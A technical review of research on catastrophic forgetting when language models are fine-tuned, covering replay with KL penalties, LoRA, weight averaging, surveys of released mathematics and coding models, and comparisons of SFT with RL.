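A more realistic test used a model with 205 million weights, pretrained on 30 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a general collection of web text, and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning stopped when the loss on held-out text began to rise. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well, but its loss on web text rose. The KL penalty, with a λ of 10, caused the least forgetting, and self-generated text worked as well as real pretraining text. Next-token prediction on replay text was only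 slightly worse.

Marek and colleagues conclude that there need not be a trade-off between learning and forgetting, but *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clear one. When a model continued pretraining on medical text, raising the share of replayed general text from 0% to 50% reduced forgetting but steadily reduced what the model learned about medicine.

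The difference may come from how each experiment added the old text. In the medical experiment, replayed text took the place of medical text. In most of Marek and colleagues' runs, it came in a separate batch, so the model trained on just as much new material as it would have without replay. They limited the extra computation by making the replay batch a quarter of the size of the new-task batch.

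According to Marek and colleagues, Kotha and Liang found in 2026 that replaying pretraining data during fine-tuning also let a model learn the target domain from less data.

### Replay for a chat model

Generating replay text is harder with a chat model. Developers typically train such a model only on the assistant's side of each conversation, so it may be unable to write realistic user prompts, and nobody has a list of prompts that covers everything it learned in pretraining. Marek and colleagues got around this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, by giving it only the token that marks the start of a text. The model produced text resembling pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program.

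They fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on MMLU and two other tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's Verilog but lowered its scores on those tests. Because Meta has not published the Llama pretraining data, they substituted the public pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3, and compared self-generated text with that.

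With the KL penalty, both kinds of text almost completely prevented forgetting. Next-token prediction on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that, as in the "cat" and "dog" example, the loss may have trained Llama to imitate a second unfamiliar source on top of the Verilog, but they did not test this separately. Next-token prediction did worse than the KL penalty even on self-generated text, and they attribute this to its noisier updates and the small batches.

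The choice of loss therefore matters more than the choice of text for a developer without the original data. But the KL penalty requires running the base model alongside the model being trained, or at least storing the base model's predictions.

The experiment's three tests of forgetting all measure knowledge, which pretraining-like text can be expected to protect. They don't test whether the model still follows instructions or refuses harmful requests. Those abilities came from later training, and the model's start-token samples may barely cover them. The experiment also measured success on the new task by accuracy at predicting Verilog tokens, not by whether the model could write working hardware code.

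### The capacity limit

Replay cannot help a model that has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store two to four bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights can hold at most about three megabytes, however much text it is trained on.

They pretrained two such models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish with KL penalties of different strengths. One had seen 20 tokens per weight in pretraining, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of compute, and it improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had seen 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per weight. Its English got worse whenever its Spanish improved, and changing the strength of the penalty only changed how much Spanish it gained and how much English it lost.

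This comparison alone could mislead, because the first model had learned less English and so had less to lose. The team also trained models of different sizes to the same English loss, and the larger ones forgot less. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target even after 100 passes through the data. In a similar experiment with web text and mathematics, adding replay reduced forgetting far more than increasing the model's size did.

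Small models are the most likely to reach this limit, since developers often train them on as much text as large ones. For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest, with 375 billion weights, was pretrained on about 40 tokens per weight, while the model with 3.7 billion weights was pretrained on more than 4,000. It is unknown how close either is to saturation. Marek and colleagues inferred capacity from model size and pretraining loss, without measuring stored information directly, and most of their models had no more than 46 million weights.

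### Replay at high learning rates

A low learning rate also reduces forgetting, but it makes training slower. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models with 6 million weights until all of them reached the same loss on Spanish. At low learning rates, the number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to the rate. Below a certain rate, going lower added steps without further reducing forgetting.

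Replay let the team use a high learning rate, so the model reached the target loss on Spanish much sooner and still forgot little English. To save time, the team put Spanish and replayed English in the same batch and used plain next-token prediction on both. Training on old text adds computation, but replay can save more by reducing the number of steps. The team showed this only on very small models.

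### Whether LoRA protects old abilities

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, and many developers also expect it to reduce forgetting. For each frozen weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their scaled product to W. The rank r is the number of columns in A and rows in B. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.8%. They argue that with so few numbers to adjust, the model cannot move far from where it started.

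In Marek and colleagues' mathematics experiment, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, had found that it forgets less. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using either billions of tokens of plain text or a smaller set of questions and answers for each subject. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on three tests of common sense and science after training. Higher scores mean less forgetting. The last column gives the method that Biderman and colleagues judged, from the full set of runs, to balance learning and forgetting better.

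| New training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA rank | Better balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, plain text | 54.5 | 61.7 | 256 | LoRA |
| Code, questions and answers | 41.4 | 50.9 | 64 | LoRA |
| Mathematics, plain text | 61.3 | 61.6 | 256 | Similar at first, then full fine-tuning |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 55.9 | 56.7 | 256 | Full fine-tuning |

LoRA's advantage was large for code but almost absent for mathematics. Full fine-tuning also learned much more from plain mathematical text, reaching 29.3% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 20.3% for LoRA. Marek and colleagues compared the methods only on mathematics, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

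The learning rate probably explains part of the remaining difference between the results. Biderman and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method separately and found LoRA very sensitive to it. Marek and colleagues used the same low rate, 0.00001, for every method, which may have been a poor choice for LoRA. Their result shows that LoRA does not guarantee less forgetting, but it is weak evidence that LoRA usually causes more forgetting.

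*Optimizer-Model Consistency* tested a range of learning rates and found that full fine-tuning did better than LoRA, because lowering the rate makes full fine-tuning learn less and forget less too. A developer can therefore get the supposed benefit of LoRA without using it. Higher LoRA ranks, which come closer to full fine-tuning, generally gave a better balance between learning and forgetting. But at 7 billion weights the paper tested only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had also found full fine-tuning better. It tested code only on GPT-2-small, a far smaller model, so it did not check whether LoRA's advantage on code in larger models holds across a range of learning rates.

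*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, so learning less does not fully explain LoRA's lower forgetting. The paper also found exceptions, and the scaling of the added matrices affected the result.

### Averaging the weights from before and after

In 2023, researchers were already comparing several remedies for the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found that one of the simplest worked best. They took the model's weights from before RLHF and from after it, and averaged each pair:

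$$\theta_{\text{average}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

The averaged model is the old model at α = 0 and the fully trained one at α = 1. A developer can try many values of α after a single training run, without any old data. The averaged model is the same size as the original and takes no more compute to run.

Lin and colleagues worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, partly because its pretraining data is public, so they could also test replay. They first trained the model to follow instructions, then on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best answer to each, and they trained the model on those answers. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

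The team compared averaging with stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, LoRA, and a penalty on changes in the model's outputs. All of these methods reduced forgetting but also reduced the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. In separate runs with PPO, it also did much better than a KL penalty on the reward. That penalty only partly reduced forgetting, as OpenAI had found with InstructGPT.

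Replay came closer to matching averaging. Lin and colleagues mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data, which beat averaging on reading but not on common sense or translation. They suggest that the replayed text was too small a sample to cover every ability. By their figures, it was at most 1.6 billion of 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 0.13% (the paper gives the share as 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another). They trained on this text with next-token prediction, not the KL penalty that later worked better for Marek and colleagues, so the comparison does not show whether averaging beats the best form of replay.

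Averaging presumably works because the two models have much in common. Lin and colleagues argue that it helps most in the early layers, which handle basic features of language that old and new tasks share. When they averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the scores on older tasks improved. They then divided the layers into three blocks and chose a separate averaging ratio for each. On Zephyr-7B-β, a released chat model, this raised the reading score from 37.47 to 38.93, the translation score from 36.55 to 37.23, and the win rate in a chat comparison from 8.10% to 9.32%. These gains are small, and they acknowledge that averaging did not remove the alignment tax entirely.

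### What developers of open models do

Some recent open models use methods similar to both remedies. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an extra "PTX loss" during RL, the same kind of term as in InstructGPT's PPO-ptx. It is meant to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of RL tasks. The developers describe the added data as hand-selected, high-quality samples but do not say that it is pretraining text. They report that the added loss substantially improved performance across a wider range of domains.

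Replay is also used earlier in training. *EvoLM* (2025) examined models that continued pretraining on specialised text before SFT and RL. This made them forget general knowledge, which could hurt even their later performance on the specialised tasks. The remedy was to mix in a small amount of the original pretraining data, 8 billion tokens in the main experiments.

Other developers do the reverse and add data typical of fine-tuning to earlier training stages. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final pretraining stage, on 0.9 trillion tokens, that adds examples of reasoning and of AI agents at work. The developers then merge the weights of four checkpoints. The K2-Horizon team also introduces agent data midway through training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) examines when to pretrain on fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning may need to change a model less if the model has already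 seen such data.

*K2-Horizon* also gives the most detailed recent account of merging weights. Its developers used RL to train five copies of the 375-billion-weight model, each in one area such as web search or tool use, and then combined them in a few minutes. For most weights, they averaged only the copies that had changed that weight, so a change made by a single copy kept its full size. For matrices that all five had changed, they used a method that corrects for overlapping changes. Finally, they ran SFT on 330 billion tokens, mainly of examples generated by other companies' models.

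The table shows scores at each stage. "Specialist" is the copy trained for that kind of task.

| Test | Before RL | Specialist | Merged | After final SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing (BrowseComp) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 72.8 |
| Banking support (τ³-Banking) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 34.0 |
| Expert questions (HLE) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| Factual recall (Omniscience) | 23.5 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
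| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 37.8 | none trained | 46.1 | 70.2 |

Merging kept about two thirds of the specialist's gain on banking support and nearly all of the gain on expert questions. The merged model was better than the specialist on web browsing, and it also improved on command-line tasks, for which the team had trained no specialist.

These scores mostly cover abilities that the developers were trying to improve, so they are a poor test of forgetting. They do not measure what each specialist lost outside its own area, or whether merging restored it. Factual recall is the closest to an older ability in the table. It rose by one point from before RL to the merge, then fell by 1.5 points during the final SFT, ending slightly below where it started.

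## Released models fine-tuned on mathematics and code

Developers often make a mathematics or coding model by training a general chat model on worked solutions, many of them written by a stronger model. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of how such training can harm a model's other abilities, and looked at models that learn one set of instructions after another. In October 2026 Tang and colleagues tested 19 fine-tuned models, 16 of them popular releases, and found that scores on general abilities had fallen by an average of 33.2 percentage points. It is much less clear how much of the drop occurred because the models had lost these abilities and how much because they had only stopped using them.

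### The survey of 19 models

Eight of the models specialise in mathematics and eight in coding. All 16 come from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. Tang and colleagues trained the other three on 40,000 English meal descriptions to estimate the nutrients in a meal. They compared each model with its base model on the task it was trained for and on several other tasks.

The table shows average scores in percent. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems, and MGSM contains school mathematics problems in ten languages. CoQA contains questions asked during a conversation about a text. MathIF combines mathematics problems with formatting rules. The last column is for SFT-as-context, the remedy the paper proposes.

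| Models | Test | Base model | Fine-tuned | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Mathematics | IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Mathematics | MathIF, formatting rules | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | MGSM, language of answer | 90.6 | 50.2 | 87.5 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Coding | IFEval | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Coding | SQuAD 2.0 | 86.1 | 62.5 | 83.3 |
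| Coding | CoQA | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Nutrition | Replies in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Nutrition | Recognises input that is not food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

The fine-tuned models were much better at their own tasks, but a user often needs old and new abilities in the same answer. One MathIF problem requires the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1, in a reply with no capital letters. The base model used only lower case but got the mathematics wrong. The fine-tuned model found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but broke the formatting rule by calling it R(x). Over the whole test, the share of replies with correct mathematics rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the share that were both correct and properly formatted fell from 21.1% to 15.1%.

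The nutrition model that gave a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!" is a more extreme case, because its prompt included instructions for such input. The model was supposed to identify input unrelated to food, set every nutrient to zero, and not invent a meal. It was also supposed to write its explanation in the language of the description. The models saw this prompt throughout their training, always with a meal described in English, and evidently learned to ignore those instructions.

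### What the selection and the scoring leave open

The 33.2-point fall is an average over 11 test results, including the two nutrition results, which fell by about 75 points each. Without those two, the average fall is 23.7 points, which is still large and describes the released models better.

Those models are a narrow sample. All 16 descend from six base models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and six of the eight coding models belong to one series, OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron. The developers also trained the models mostly on long reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. The survey therefore provides little evidence about models from other families or about SFT on short answers. It also cannot separate the effects of the data, the learning rate and the length of training, because the developers chose all of these for their own purposes.

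Several of the scores measure the form of an answer. The MGSM score measures how often replies use the word for "answer" in the right language, whether or not the mathematics is correct. For the nutrition models, the scoring program searches each reply for phrases such as "contributes about". If it finds one, it marks the reply as English or, when the input is not food, as an invented meal. A drop in these scores shows a real fault, but it does not show that a model can no longer understand French or distinguish a greeting from a description of food.

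The losses on the reading tests, SQuAD 2.0 and CoQA, are harder to attribute to unusual formatting, because Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash judged whether the answers were correct. One coding model still lost 73.4 points on CoQA. However, the coding models wrote an average of 13,021 tokens per CoQA question, most of it presumably reasoning, when a few words would have been enough. Behavior learned from long programming problems may have interfered with reading a short passage.

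Tang and colleagues also checked 11 models that other developers had trained with RL, mostly on mathematics. Their average IFEval score barely changed, from 42.8 to 42.6. This fits the claim that RL causes less forgetting, but the two starting models, both distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, already had low scores. The smaller one followed all the instructions in only 36.8% of prompts, so its score had less room to fall than that of a model that starts above 70%.

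### A remedy that leaves the fine-tuned model as it is

SFT-as-context requires no training. The fine-tuned model first answers the question. The base model then receives the question, that answer and fixed instructions to keep the answer unless it finds a definite error or a violated requirement. In the polynomial example, the base model copied the correct solution and changed the capital letters to lowercase.

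The method kept about 95% of the gain on AIME 2024 and restored most of the general scores. On MathIF, 30.7% of its replies were both correct and properly formatted, compared with 27.2% for a selector that always picks the better of the two models' own answers. The second step added at most 13% to the number of tokens generated for mathematics and coding, but a developer has to keep both models available.

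None of this shows that the fine-tuned model retained its old abilities, because the final reply comes from the unmodified base model, which could already follow instructions. Tang and colleagues also gave the nutrition models' answers to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had no part in the fine-tuning, and Gemini's estimates improved. The method combines two models' abilities, so it would work just as well if the fine-tuned model had lost every ability except estimating nutrition.

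In a control experiment, the nutrition models received their own answers as context, with the same instructions to check for errors. They recognised only 17.9% of non-food inputs, and 1.3% of their replies were in the user's language, so a second look and an explicit reminder were not enough to restore the old behaviour. The team also tried averaging the two models' word probabilities at each step. This mostly failed because the fine-tuned model gave the English word "contributes" such a high probability that it was often still chosen after averaging. This suggests that fine-tuning created a very strong habit, which can either hide an ability or replace it.

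The base model can also keep harmful answers that it should reject. In a further test, the first answers came from models whose weights had been edited to remove their ability to refuse harmful requests. The base models complied with 17% of the harmful requests on their own, and with 62% when they saw the edited models' answers.

### Evidence that abilities survive

To find out whether an ability has survived fine-tuning, researchers have to elicit it from the fine-tuned model. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan tried this in their 2023 paper *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. A language model has to infer its task from the prompt, and fine-tuning can bias that inference towards the new task. As Palit and colleagues recount, a different prompt can restore abilities that seemed lost, so the model must still have had them.

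Zheng and colleagues' 2025 work on "spurious forgetting" supported the same view by showing that brief retraining could restore a model's access to facts about invented people. They attributed such losses to a disrupted "task alignment", the link between a kind of question and the knowledge needed to answer it. Freezing the model's lower layers during fine-tuning substantially reduced forgetting in four series of tasks. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that this alignment often extends only to the first few tokens of an answer. If so, a small change in how a model begins its replies could look like a large loss of knowledge.

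Palit and colleagues have since found hidden facts in an ordinary pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B. They selected real-world facts that the model knew, then fine-tuned it on new facts without replay. One run used facts about invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities and languages, and the other used facts about real products and their manufacturers. Recall of the old facts fell in both runs. It partly recovered as the model learned about the invented people, but kept falling in the product run.

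None of the new facts had an answer that began with the same token as an old answer, so early in training every new fact pushed the model towards the same new group of answers. This common push caused the same kind of shift that had hidden old facts in the team's experiments with invented biographies. In those experiments, a person's invented name gave no clue to their employer, so the model eventually had to learn each person separately. The common push then became a hindrance, and further training removed it. But a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the common push remained useful and the old facts stayed hidden.

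To test this, the team took the total change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix, ΔW, and subtracted its largest single component:

$$W_{\text{edited}}=W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W-\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}$$

Here u₁ and v₁ are the directions along which the update is strongest, and σ₁ is its strength along them. The edit restored most of the old facts in both runs, while subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, which could mean that it simply undid some of the fine-tuning. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the ordinary one at the same accuracy on the new ones.

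This is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning can hide knowledge in a pretrained model without erasing it, but it covers only facts and one small model. If skills behave the same way, mathematics and coding models may resemble the run with the products, since their training examples share much useful structure. In that case, further training would not restore their old abilities.

### Repairing a model from its own internal states

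In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to restore skills that models lose during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 12 narrow datasets and tested them on 15 general benchmarks. One dataset, SNIPS-7, teaches a model to sort requests to a voice assistant into types. After training on 4,000 such requests, Qwen's score fell from 39.3 to 0.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 56.1 to 1.8 on HumanEval, a coding test. Scores on multiple-choice tests fell much less, with MMLU dropping from 71.8 to 61.8.

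The repair leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged. A small side network takes the model's internal states at six layers as input and adds a correction just before the model chooses its next token. A gate scales the correction according to the prompt, so that the model can still do its new task. To avoid training a side network for every model, the team trained a generator network that produces one from the differences between a fine-tuned model's internal states and the base model's on 150 general prompts. They trained the generator on models fine-tuned on nine of the datasets and tested it on models fine-tuned on the other three.

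For the SNIPS model, the repair raised the MATH score from 0.0 to 35.8 and the HumanEval score from 1.8 to 36.0. The side network has 9.57 million weights, about 0.13% of the size of Qwen, and works from the fine-tuned model's states. The side network is unlikely to have learned competition mathematics by itself, so the fine-tuned model had probably kept much of what it needed. A model trained to reply with the name of a category may well score zero on MATH without having forgotten any mathematics.

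The recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because the repair networks trained on labelled examples for the same 15 benchmarks, including 7,466 for MATH. Some repaired models did better than the base model. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the SNIPS model scored 55.7 after repair, compared with 51.4 for the original Qwen. The side network therefore added new ability as well as restoring what was lost. Replacing the tailored repairs with one shared side network lowered the average general score by only 2.24 points, so much of the benefit did not depend on what a particular model had lost.

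Llama recovered less. Its MATH score fell from 19.9 to 0.0 after training on SNIPS-7, and the repair brought it back to 9.4. We can't determine from this experiment whether the remaining gap is real loss or a limit of the repair. Briefly retraining the model itself on part of the old task, as Zheng and colleagues did with facts, would be more informative. That test is harder to design for a skill, because any example that helps a model recover the skill may also improve it.

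### The same demonstrations for two models

The released models differ in too many ways to show why one forgets more than another. In controlled experiments, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*) trained models on mathematics and found that the benefits of RL spread more widely to other subjects than those of SFT, with less loss of existing abilities. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*) reused the data from that study on two base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

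For SFT, both models were trained on the same 40,000 worked solutions, generated by the larger Qwen3-32B and filtered for quality. For RL, they were trained with GRPO on 48,000 problems, and a program checked their final answers. The table gives scores in percent. The new-task gain is the average over four mathematics tests, and the prior-task drop is the average over 14 tests in other areas. Both were calculated from the published scores. A negative drop means the average score rose.

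| | Qwen base | Qwen SFT | Qwen RL | Gemma base | Gemma SFT | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 1.6 | 78.6 |
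| HaluEval | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |
| **New-task gain** | | **26** | **12** | | **2** | **2** |
| **Prior-task drop** | | **16** | **−3** | | **26** | **−1** |

SFT lowered Gemma's score on all 14 tests outside mathematics but raised Qwen's on four of them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the teacher, Qwen3-32B, suited Qwen better. The teacher probably solves problems in ways that a smaller model from the same family already tends to use, so learning to imitate it changes the smaller model less.

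This is plausible, but the experiment had only one teacher, and the two students already differed before SFT. Gemma had been trained to follow instructions and had higher scores to lose on several tests. On CoQA and HaluEval, both models ended up with the same score after SFT, and Gemma's higher starting points there account for nearly half of the difference in their total losses. The better evidence for compatibility is that Qwen gained and Gemma lost on both GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and ACPBench, a planning test. An experiment with a second teacher, from Gemma's family, would test the explanation properly.

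SFT and RL both improved Gemma's mathematics scores by about two points, but only SFT caused a large drop on prior tasks. With Qwen, SFT raised mathematics scores more than twice as much as RL did, and this larger gain may explain part of SFT's larger drop on prior tasks. For both models, the SFT runs used a learning rate 50 times that of the RL runs.

Some of the SFT scores again reflect the form of the answers. HaluEval asks for "Yes" or "No" on whether a statement contains made-up information. Random answers would be right about half the time, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the scoring found no usable answers. Both SFT models also scored zero on a science test that limited each response to 4,096 tokens. Their training examples could be up to four times as long, so their reasoning may have reached the limit before they gave an answer.

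RL also caused losses, on six of the 14 tests for Qwen and ten for Gemma. When asked to look up facts about axolotls, the Qwen RL model made the correct tool call, but then generated the rest of the exchange itself and called the tool again, which made the answer wrong. In another failure, it accepted the claim that the magazine *First for Women* started before *Arthur's Magazine*, although the text it was given dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s.

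### Which strategies survive training

Cheng and colleagues explain these patterns with a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy, then carries it out. Forgetting occurs when training stops the language model from picking a strategy required for another task.

Let z be a strategy and let M(xᵢ) be the set of strategies that work on training problem xᵢ. The overlap c(x′, xᵢ) measures how similar a new problem x′ is to that training problem, as the model represents them. The strategies that survive on the new problem are those with the greatest total support from training:

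$$S_{\text{RL}}(x')=\arg\max_z\sum_i c(x',x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[z\in M(x_i)]\qquad S_{\text{SFT}}(x')=\arg\max_z\sum_i c(x',x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[z=z_i]$$

The symbol **1** equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise, and zᵢ is the strategy in the example solution. In RL, a training problem supports every strategy that solves it, and the model keeps the base model's relative preferences among those strategies. In SFT, the problem supports only the strategy the teacher used.

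Suppose a base model uses algebra on 60% of problems, tries cases on 30% and answers from memory on 10%. Algebra and trying cases both solve the training problem, and the teacher's solution tries cases. After RL, the model uses algebra 67% of the time and tries cases 33%, the same two-to-one ratio as before. After SFT, it always tries cases. If a similar new problem can be solved only with algebra, the SFT model has forgotten how to solve it. If the new problem can be solved only from memory, both models fail.

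RL therefore protects an old ability only if the strategy behind it also works on the training problems. Even then, a strategy that solves only some of those problems can be displaced by one that solves more. The model can thus forget an ability even if RL preserves the base model's preferences among the strategies that remain. For the same reason, KL divergence from the base model is a limited guide to forgetting on a particular task.

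The theorem depends on strong assumptions. All tasks draw on one fixed list of strategies, and the model's representation of each problem stays frozen during training. The training problems must not overlap in that representation, although the result extends to problems whose representations are linearly independent. The model must be able to fit all the training answers, and training must run until it converges. RL must include a KL penalty that is very small but not zero. Without the penalty, the model keeps only the working strategies it preferred most at the start, which in the example means algebra alone.

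GPQA-Diamond is an exception to the general pattern, since Qwen scored 56.1 after SFT and only 47.3 after RL. A second RL run that added coding problems reached 49.7. These results are consistent with the theorem, because if the teacher's strategy suits the new task, SFT makes the model use it every time, whereas RL may leave some probability on strategies that fail. But nobody could have predicted the exception from the theorem, because there is no way to list a real language model's strategies or to tell in advance which ones a science question needs.

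Cheng and colleagues examined the Qwen model's strategies before and after RL. They collected 16 answers per model to each of 240 questions and had another language model group them by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theorem would suggest. However, 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These could be methods the base model uses rarely, which a larger sample would have included. The team did not apply this analysis to the SFT models, so the claim that SFT keeps only the teacher's strategies is based on the mathematics and the benchmark scores.

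RL can also make rare successes disappear in the subject being trained. On AIME 2024, it raised Qwen's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 15.7% to 33.5%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 27 of the 30 at least once and the RL model only 25. The base model had solved one of the two missing problems three times and the other once, so the difference could easily be chance. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so it is very hard to prove that a model has lost an ability completely.

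## The MIT study: divergence from the base model as a predictor of forgetting

In September 2025, Shenfeld and two colleagues at MIT proposed that the KL divergence from the base model predicts how much a model has forgotten. In a small image network, they found that it accounted for nearly all the variation in forgetting, whether the network was trained with SFT or RL. They also argued that RL forgets less because, among the ways to solve a new task, it tends towards those closest to the base model. They call this principle RL's Razor, and their paper appeared at ICLR 2026. The link between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models, and the proof behind the principle depends on conditions that real training does not meet.

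### Language models and a robot

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and a tool-use task that requires the model to write the correct call to an external program. SFT and RL used the same prompts. For SFT on mathematics, they sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one that reached the correct result, which they found for 96% of the problems. They used GPT-4o in the same way for chemistry and got solutions to all the questions.

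For RL, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They left out the usual penalty for diverging from the base model, so any tendency to stay close to it had to come from the training method itself.

The team trained dozens of models with different settings:

| Setting | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.00009 | 0.00001 to 0.00005 |
| Passes through the data | 1 or 2 | 1 |
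| Batch | 16 to 128 examples | 8 prompts with 64 answers each |

They then plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its average score on six older tests: HellaSwag, MMLU, IFEval, TruthfulQA, HumanEval and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. To compare the methods, they kept only the models within two points of the Pareto frontier and fitted a smooth curve to them.

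As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on the older tests barely changed. With SFT on mathematics, those scores dropped sharply even when the model improved only slightly at the new task. On chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept more of their old abilities at first but lost them quickly as accuracy on the new task rose. Mathematics may have been the worst case because the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at great length, while a 3B chat model normally does not.

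The learning rates for SFT and RL overlap, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one by Cheng and colleagues. The search may still have missed good settings for SFT. Joshi and colleagues later found that a model trained with SFT at a low learning rate could learn from the same chemistry data with little forgetting.

The team repeated the SFT runs on chemistry with the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5. The larger models started with better general scores, but they too lost a lot of prior performance when trained to high accuracy on chemistry.

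A robot experiment produced the same pattern. OpenVLA-7B, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, learned to pick up a can in a simulator. The team measured forgetting by how well the model could still open and close drawers. For SFT, they collected successful demonstrations from another robot model, RT-1, with the can in 100 starting positions. For RL, they used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO.

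Benchmark scores can fall just because a model has changed the format of its answers, so the team also compared internal representations. They fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to the base model and to RL and SFT models with similar accuracy on the new task, then measured how closely each tuned model matched the base model in which paragraphs it represented as similar. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. SFT had therefore changed more than the format of answers, although a changed representation does not prove that an ability is gone.

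### ParityMNIST

Searching for the cause of forgetting takes hundreds of training runs, and RL on a language model takes too much compute to repeat that many times. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore built a much smaller task, ParityMNIST, from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network sees a digit and must name any digit of the same parity. If the image shows a 4, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct.

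So a network can score 100% by always answering 0 to even digits, by alternating between 0 and 4, or by spreading its answers over all five even digits, and the RL runs rewarded all of these equally. Language tasks are similar because a model can explain a correct solution in many ways.

The team pretrained a three-layer network on 500 of these images and 500 from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. For each digit, they drew the training label at random from the five correct ones, so the base network learned to spread its answers among them. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured forgetting on the clothing pictures.

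They compared five ways of fine-tuning:

- GRPO without a KL penalty
- GRPO with a KL penalty
- SFT with the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit
- SFT with 0 or 4 at random for even digits, and 1 or 5 for odd digits
- SFT with "oracle" labels, drawn from the correct distribution closest to the base network's own answers

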